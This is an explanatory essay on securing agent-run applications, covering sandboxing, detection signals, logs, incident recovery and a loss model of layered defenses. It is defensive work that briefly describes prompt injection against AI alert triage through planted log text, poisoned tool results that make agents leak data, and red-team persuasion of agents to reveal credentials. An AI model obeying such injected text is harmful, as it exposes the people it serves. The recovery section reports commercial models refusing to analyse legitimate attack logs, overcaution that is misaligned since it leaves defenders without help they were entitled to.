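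Restricting access to the best models gives defenders a head start of only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In an Anthropic comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

So far this has barely shown up in attack records. Lbath and colleagues found no drop in the time to attack, and Garrity found about as many flaws exploited within a month of publication as in 2024 and 2025. But both datasets end around the middle of 2026, before GLM 5.3 came out in August, so it is too early to be reassured by them.

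Most of these tests involve memory errors. Attackers could exploit Langflow with a single web request, so they didn't need a frontier model's skill. For agent-run applications, that new skill probably matters most in the layers underneath, such as the kernel an operator relies on to contain a compromised program. An unpatched host kernel is now a weaker boundary than it was a year ago.

### What to do before a fix is available

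Containment limits what an attacker gains from an exploit while the operator waits for a fix. How much this helps depends on what is in the sandbox. If the sandbox holds a password for all 200 firms' records, the attacker can copy every invoice in about 17 minutes, so containment barely helps the customers. If each firm has its own copy and password, the loss stays at one firm, even if the fix takes a month.

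The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for dividing software into compartments as moderate, mainly because of Chrome, where reports of one type of cross-site bug fell from nine to two in six months after Google separated websites from one another. They found no measured outcome for least privilege.

For Langflow, Sysdig recommended restricting access, requiring authentication and monitoring outgoing connections. Operators of other programs can take similar measures, and can close outgoing connections instead of only monitoring them:

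- **Remove public access.** The operator can block the vulnerable route or switch off the feature behind it. For the layout bug, the company could stop accepting layouts and print every invoice in a standard design. It has to stop using the stored layouts too, since one of them may already be hostile.
- **Require authentication.** A login page in front of the program keeps out strangers who scan the internet for a known flaw. It does nothing about the layout bug or the missing ownership check, because the attacker in both cases is a customer with a valid login.
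- **Close outgoing connections.** This prevents the attacker's code from downloading more tools or sending data to an outside server. The exploit itself still works, and the attacker can still read stolen data from an invoice page.

The first measure is usually the strongest, and also the most disruptive. An operator can apply any of these measures in minutes, so they are useful even when a patch is only a day away. Sysdig also advised replacing keys as a precaution. That should come after the first measure, or an attacker can steal the new keys too.

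### Signals that don't depend on the flaw

Attackers can get into a program in many ways, but what they do next varies much less. On Sysdig's Langflow honeypots, they ran shell commands from Python and sent the results to another machine. Elastic lists four signs it considers durable: a program starts an unexpected shell or downloader, something collects credentials, someone uses those credentials, or a program contacts an unusual address. An operator can watch for these without knowing which flaw the attacker used.

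This works well for the invoice service because its normal behaviour is so narrow.

| Signal | Normal behaviour | How an attacker could avoid the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts a shell | Never, if it runs the bill converter directly | Stay inside the service's Python process |
| Reads files with secrets | Only at startup | Take the password from memory |
| Contacts a new address | Only three permitted addresses | Use one of the three, or an invoice page |
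| Uses a credential from a new place | Only from the company's own address | Use it from inside the service |

The attacker's commands run under the service's own account, so an alert triggered only by unknown users will miss them. Two of Sysdig's four example detection rules depend on lists of known hostile servers, and an attacker with a new server would evade those rules. It is safer to raise an alarm about any address other than the service's three addresses.

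Coding agents are harder to monitor because they routinely start shells and download packages. Elastic suggests adjusting the noisy rules to the machine's role and to which program started which, but keeping the four main alerts on even for approved agents. Sysdig and Elastic both sell detection software, and neither reports how many attacks its rules miss or how many false alarms they cause.

Models can help sort the alerts, as they did at Hugging Face, where they flagged the intrusion. But Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence that models help as weak. One vendor reported that 80% of its system's detections were correct, while in another test AI triage missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. An attacker also misled a model by planting text in a log, a form of prompt injection against the defender.

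An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it quickly. Criminal groups often break in and then hand over access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The company could let its monitoring software disconnect the invoice service automatically if the service starts a shell. A false alarm would interrupt service to 200 firms, so automatic disconnection is better suited to signals that the service never produces in normal use.

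### Logic bugs need the application's own logs

None of these signals appears when the bookkeeper at firm A opens firm B's invoice, because the service behaves as it would for a permitted request. Detecting the mistake requires a record of who made the request, which firm she belongs to, which invoice she opened and which firm owns it.

With those four facts in a log, a simple rule can raise an alarm whenever the two firms differ. A developer who forgot the ownership check might not think of this rule either, but once somebody discovers the bug, the company can still search the old entries and tell each firm exactly which invoices were exposed. A log of only web addresses and times would not contain enough information to do this.

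Unusual volume is another clue. If a bookkeeper who normally opens 20 invoices a day suddenly opens 3,000 in numerical order, it is worth calling to check, but opening a single competitor's invoice will not stand out.

Agents have the same problem. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result has caused an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this adds delay and can miss attacks.

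The service should send its logs to another machine as it writes them, because an attacker who can run code in the service can also edit logs kept in its own directory. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for well over 90 days, because some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400. At 10,000 invoices a day and 200 bytes an entry, the invoice service would need only about 800 megabytes to store 400 days of logs.

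### When the sandbox hides the attack

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch running programs for the kinds of behaviour described above. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor it. Cowork's virtual machine appears from the host as one opaque process, so the detection software can't inspect the programs inside.

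As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs. Administrators can use these to investigate an incident, but Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. It lists the problem among the risks it missed and advises other developers to expect to discuss it early.

The company would face the same choice if it moved the invoice service from a container to a small virtual machine. It could install detection software inside the machine, but an attacker who took over its kernel could switch that software off. The host can still observe the machine's network traffic, so the alarm about new addresses would keep working. The move seems worthwhile for this service, provided the company sets up the logs and network alarms first. A stronger sandbox with no live view inside may be unacceptable to a business that must monitor every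 employee's computer.

### Recovery in order

Suppose an alarm shows that the invoice service has started a shell. The company should then take these steps.

1. **Isolate the service.** The engineer cuts its network connections but leaves it running, because a shutdown would erase whatever is in memory. She also suspends the nightly replacement of the virtual machine, which would delete the evidence on its disk.
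2. **Preserve the logs.** She copies the logs from the service, the database, the proxy and the credential broker, along with the machine's disk and memory, to a place the service can't write to. If she wants a model to analyse them, she should choose one in advance. Commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs because of their safety rules, so the company used an open-weight model on its own servers.
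3. **Revoke the credentials.** This includes every secret the service could read, whether or not the logs show a theft, and any new keys the attacker may have created with them. Stolen keys work from anywhere, so the first three steps should take minutes.
4. **Rebuild from a clean image.** The image has to come from before the attack or from code that somebody has checked, since the attacker had a repository token. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now routinely attack backups, so the company should keep its clean copies where its ordinary accounts can't change them.
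5. **Fix the flaw.** The engineer does this before reconnecting the service, and tests that the original attack fails. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability.
6. **Inspect everything that left the sandbox.** This means database records, stored layouts, changes to the repository, backup scripts and any memory files that the agent will read again. She has to check the layouts before the service goes back online, but the rest can continue afterwards.

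A restart gets the service working again within a minute and removes the attacker's program, but the new copy has the same bug and loads the same hostile layout, so the attack may repeat the next time somebody prints an invoice. Even if the engineer deletes the layout, the attacker can upload it again. If a script takes one minute to do so after each nightly restart, the attacker still controls the service for all but one minute of the day. Replacing the passwords without fixing the bug doesn't help either, because the attacker can read the new ones from the restarted service.

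## How the layers combine

The company behind the invoice service can spend its next week of work on the sandbox, the credential broker or another code review. To choose, the engineer needs to know roughly what each is worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A simple model can't give precise values, but it can show how the value of one layer depends on the others.

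### A model of yearly loss

Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. For remote code execution (RCE), we can divide the damage further by what the attacker reaches:

Expected yearly loss = p × (A + s × C + q × H)

- p is the chance that an attacker exploits an RCE flaw in a given year.
- A is the loss of the application's own data, here the customers' invoices.
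- C is the further loss through stolen credentials, such as a hostile change to the source code, and s is the share of that loss still exposed.
- H is the loss on the rest of the host, and q is the chance that containment fails.

Suppose p is 0.10, A is $50,000, C is $400,000 and H is $550,000. These figures are hypothetical. With no protection, s and q are both 1, and the expected loss is 0.10 × $1,000,000, or $100,000 a year. The company then adds three layers in turn:

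1. A sandbox that fails 5% of the time (q = 0.05) reduces the loss to 0.10 × ($50,000 + $400,000 + $27,500), or $47,750.
2. Moving most secrets out of the service (s = 0.1) reduces it to 0.10 × ($50,000 + $40,000 + $27,500), or $11,750.
3. A code review that halves p reduces it to $5,875.

Review would save $50,000 if it were the only layer, but it saves $5,875 as the last one, because the other two have already removed most of the damage an exploit could do. The sandbox and moving the secrets don't reduce each other's savings. At the original p, moving the secrets saves $36,000 with or without a sandbox.

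The service also lacks an ownership check. Suppose there is a 0.20 chance each year that somebody exploits this, at a cost of $50,000. That adds $10,000 to the expected annual loss, and the sandbox doesn't reduce that amount. Moving the secrets doesn't either, unless the broker also checks who owns each invoice.

| Layers in place | Loss from RCE | Loss from the logic bug | Total | Logic bug's share |
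| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 | 9% |
| Review alone | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 17% |
| Sandbox | $47,750 | $10,000 | $57,750 | 17% |
| Sandbox, secrets moved out | $11,750 | $10,000 | $21,750 | 46% |
| Sandbox, secrets moved out, review | $5,875 | $10,000 | $15,875 | 63% |

The totals in the table apply if the reviewer looks only for ways to execute code. If she also checks ownership and halves the chance of misuse, the last total falls to $10,875.

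Splitting the service into 200 copies, each holding only one firm's records, works even better as a third layer. An attacker in one copy would reach about $250 worth of invoices instead of $50,000, and the ownership bug could no longer expose another firm's records. The total would fall from $21,750 to $6,775 without any review.

Nobody knows the real values. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that even the figures engineers use for hardware are often educated guesses, and that a model is still useful if its comparisons hold over a wide range of values. The comparison between using the sandbox and moving the secrets is fairly robust in this sense. With the other figures unchanged, the sandbox saves more as long as it fails less than about 35% of the time.

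### Layers that fail together

Only 4% of flaws will get past two reviewers who each miss 20%, provided their misses are independent, but Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". The chance that both miss a flaw is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same flaws are hard for both.

Suppose 80% of flaws are easy to find and 20% are hard. The first reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 20% of all flaws. The table shows what two different colleagues would add.

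| Second reviewer | Misses, easy flaws | Misses, hard flaws | Misses overall | Both reviewers miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same strengths as the first | 5% | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Opposite strengths | 24% | 4% | 20% | 1.6% |

The two colleagues are equally good on average, but one is about eight times as useful as the other in this team. Littlewood and Strigini call the second choice "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. For the invoice service, this means spending review time on ownership and roles, which a sandbox can't recognise.

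AI models often share strengths and weaknesses. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

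Diversity still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups made no errors. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. Random inputs also understate the risk from an attacker, who would look for inputs on which most of the programs fail.

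The same problem arises when one model reviews another's code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring it by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws introduced by the model that wrote the code by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the two models share blind spots.

In the loss model, the review halved p because it missed half of the exploitable flaws. If that rate came from a test on other people's code and the ratio is 1.5, the reviewer misses 75% of the flaws in this service. The review then reduces the loss from $11,750 to about $8,800, not to $5,875. Ghanem points out that using another vendor's model may not fix this, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Conventional analysis tools don't share a model's blind spots, but they can't check authorisation rules that nobody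 has given them. Ghanem also hypothesises more broadly that models fail together when they write, defend and attack software, but nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

### One mistake, two layers

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component. Pirch and colleagues attacked four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all four enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over that code can therefore bypass the rules too. Every agent failed against at least one attack, and OpenClaw failed against all of them. Nanobot, the smallest of the four, leaves its sandbox off by default, so the researchers had to switch it on for the test.

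Configuration is another shared cause of failure. Suppose the engineer's home directory contains both her credentials and files that run outside the sandbox, and there is a 10% chance that she mounts it in the sandbox for convenience. Mounting it sets both s and q to 1. The expected loss therefore rises from $11,750 to 0.9 × $11,750 + 0.1 × $100,000, or $20,575.

Two independent mistakes, each with a 10% chance, would produce the same average loss as the shared mistake, because the model adds the losses from credentials and from the host. But the two would happen together only 1% of the time, while the shared mistake removes both protections 10% of the time. This difference matters to a company that could survive either loss but not both.

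*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, includes a separate term for such causes in the probability that two barriers both fail. It recommends barriers that use different technologies, signal paths or power sources, but warns that these differences don't guarantee independence. For the sandbox, the engineer could keep the credentials on a machine whose files she can't mount by accident.

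Layers that share no weakness can still leave a gap between them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents whose network rules blocked the direct theft of credentials. But the credentials were still in the agents' environment, so the company's red team persuaded the agents to reveal them in the chat, a route the network rules did not cover.

### Skilled attackers

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers to show that the protection extra servers add depends on the attacker. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, 13 servers take 13 times the effort of one. If all of them have the same hidden defect, the other 12 add almost no effort. Similarly, separate logins and passwords for the 200 copies of the invoice service multiply the work for an ordinary thief, but every copy runs the same code, so a flaw in the login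 check would let an attacker into all of them.

An attacker who can break the sandbox half the time (q = 0.5) raises the expected loss from $11,750 to $36,500. At that rate, moving the secrets saves more than the sandbox does.

The value q = 0.05 may also be an average across two groups of attackers. Suppose 90% of exploits come from ordinary attackers who never escape, and 10% from skilled attackers who escape half the time. The average is still 5%. Now the reviewer removes the easier bugs, which halves the number of exploits but stops only ordinary attackers. Skilled attackers now account for a fifth of the remaining exploits, so q rises to 0.10 even though the sandbox is no weaker. The review therefore reduces the loss by only 38%, from $11,750 to $7,250, although it cuts the number of exploits by 50%.

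Diversity may not help against the best attackers either. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) modelled a network whose computers ran different versions of the same software. Assuming that the versions had independent vulnerabilities exaggerated the effort an attacker would need. But that assumption made no difference for an attacker who could exploit any vulnerability, because such an attacker could get through every version anyway.

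It is also much harder to estimate q for these attackers. Littlewood and Strigini note that vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but that it is close to impossible to extrapolate from past records to a one-off attack by a hostile government. A company that expects such an attacker should probably also calculate its losses with q = 1 and make sure it could survive them.

### Is containment enough?

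In November 2025, NVIDIA's red team wrote that "containment is the only scalable solution". gVisor's developers write that a sandbox does not replace a secure architecture. These statements mostly concern different threats, so they conflict less than they seem to.

NVIDIA was writing about code that a language model generates on request and an application runs immediately. It rejected filtering that code, a defense its team had repeatedly defeated in PandasAI. The word "scalable" makes sense here. If a service generated 10,000 programs a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take 167 hours. The invoice service's own code needs only one review to cover every request it will handle.

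gVisor's warning is about routes that go around the sandbox, such as a vulnerable service on the host that the sandbox can contact. In the loss model, q therefore has to include these routes as well as true escapes, and a company that estimates q from the number of known sandbox flaws will get too low a figure.

NVIDIA's later advice shows that its team doesn't consider containment sufficient either. In January 2026, NVIDIA listed risks that can remain after its mandatory sandbox controls are in place, including kernel flaws and secrets within the agent's reach. Its July 2026 recommendations, in rough order of importance, start with access control, followed by the sandbox and then limits on outgoing traffic. The team had found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

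Anthropic, by contrast, advises developers to start with containment. This is also partly because the products differ. Claude Code usually works for one person on that person's computer, so a rule about who may talk to it would not have stopped the attack in Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which an authorised employee pasted in the hostile prompt.

The two sides do disagree about how strong gVisor is. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and says that gVisor offers "different and potentially weaker" guarantees. gVisor's developers don't accept that virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system safer. Neither gives a failure rate that would settle the disagreement. For the invoice service, the choice may not matter much. If gVisor failed 5% of the time and a virtual machine 2%, the virtual machine would save $1,650 a year, much less than moving the secrets or splitting the service would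 save.

Both gVisor's warning and the model would conflict with a broader reading of NVIDIA's slogan, that containment makes the other layers unnecessary. In the model, with a perfect sandbox (q = 0) and no other layer, the company would still expect to lose $45,000 a year from RCE and $10,000 from the ownership bug.

### Whether a sandbox makes teams less careful

All these calculations assume that the engineer reviews the code as carefully after installing the sandbox as before, but she might not. Suppose the company has no sandbox, and its review halves both the chance of RCE and the chance that somebody misuses the ownership bug. Its expected loss is $55,000. If it then installs the sandbox and stops reviewing, the loss rises to $57,750. If it keeps reviewing but the review becomes half as effective, the loss falls to about $43,300, so the sandbox is still well worth having.

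Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they feel safer. Risk homeostasis is a stronger version, in which people adjust their behaviour to maintain a personal target level of risk. *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) describes a long and bitter dispute about the stronger theory, which some critics have compared to believing in a flat earth. The dispute is mostly over road safety. One study found that drivers with seat belts followed other cars more closely, while two others looked for riskier driving and didn't find it.

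One experiment in their review may explain part of the disagreement. People who first drove without a seat belt drove faster once they put one on, but separate groups with and without belts showed no difference in speed. Another researcher argued that people don't respond to protection that leaves their own experience unchanged, such as a padded dashboard. If this carries over to software, a sandbox that removes permission prompts is more likely to change an engineer's habits than a stronger kernel boundary she never notices.

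The evidence on risk compensation in computer security is thin. Pearman, Munson and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, asked whether people with antivirus software behave less safely online, and concluded that some written answers implied they do. But one participant they quote wrote that antivirus software was necessary because work required visits to untrusted websites. The risk may have led that person to buy the software, rather than the reverse. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, tested a revised version of risk compensation theory and argues that new security products can sometimes have harmful effects.

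With agents, some of the reduction in oversight is deliberate. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and it provides a container in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval. This seems reasonable for commands, since users approved nearly all requests anyway. Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often.

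None of these studies measured care in code review, which is what matters for the ownership bug. A company could test whether sandboxing makes reviewers less careful by planting known flaws in proposed changes, telling only a random half of its reviewers that the code will run in a sandbox, and comparing how many flaws each half finds. The company would remove the planted flaws before release, so the test would put no customers at risk.

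Until somebody runs such a test, the company can reduce the danger by setting its review rules in advance. A change to logins, authorisation or database queries should get the same review however strong the sandbox is. The engineer can spend less time reviewing one-off scripts that run in an empty sandbox with no secrets and no network access.
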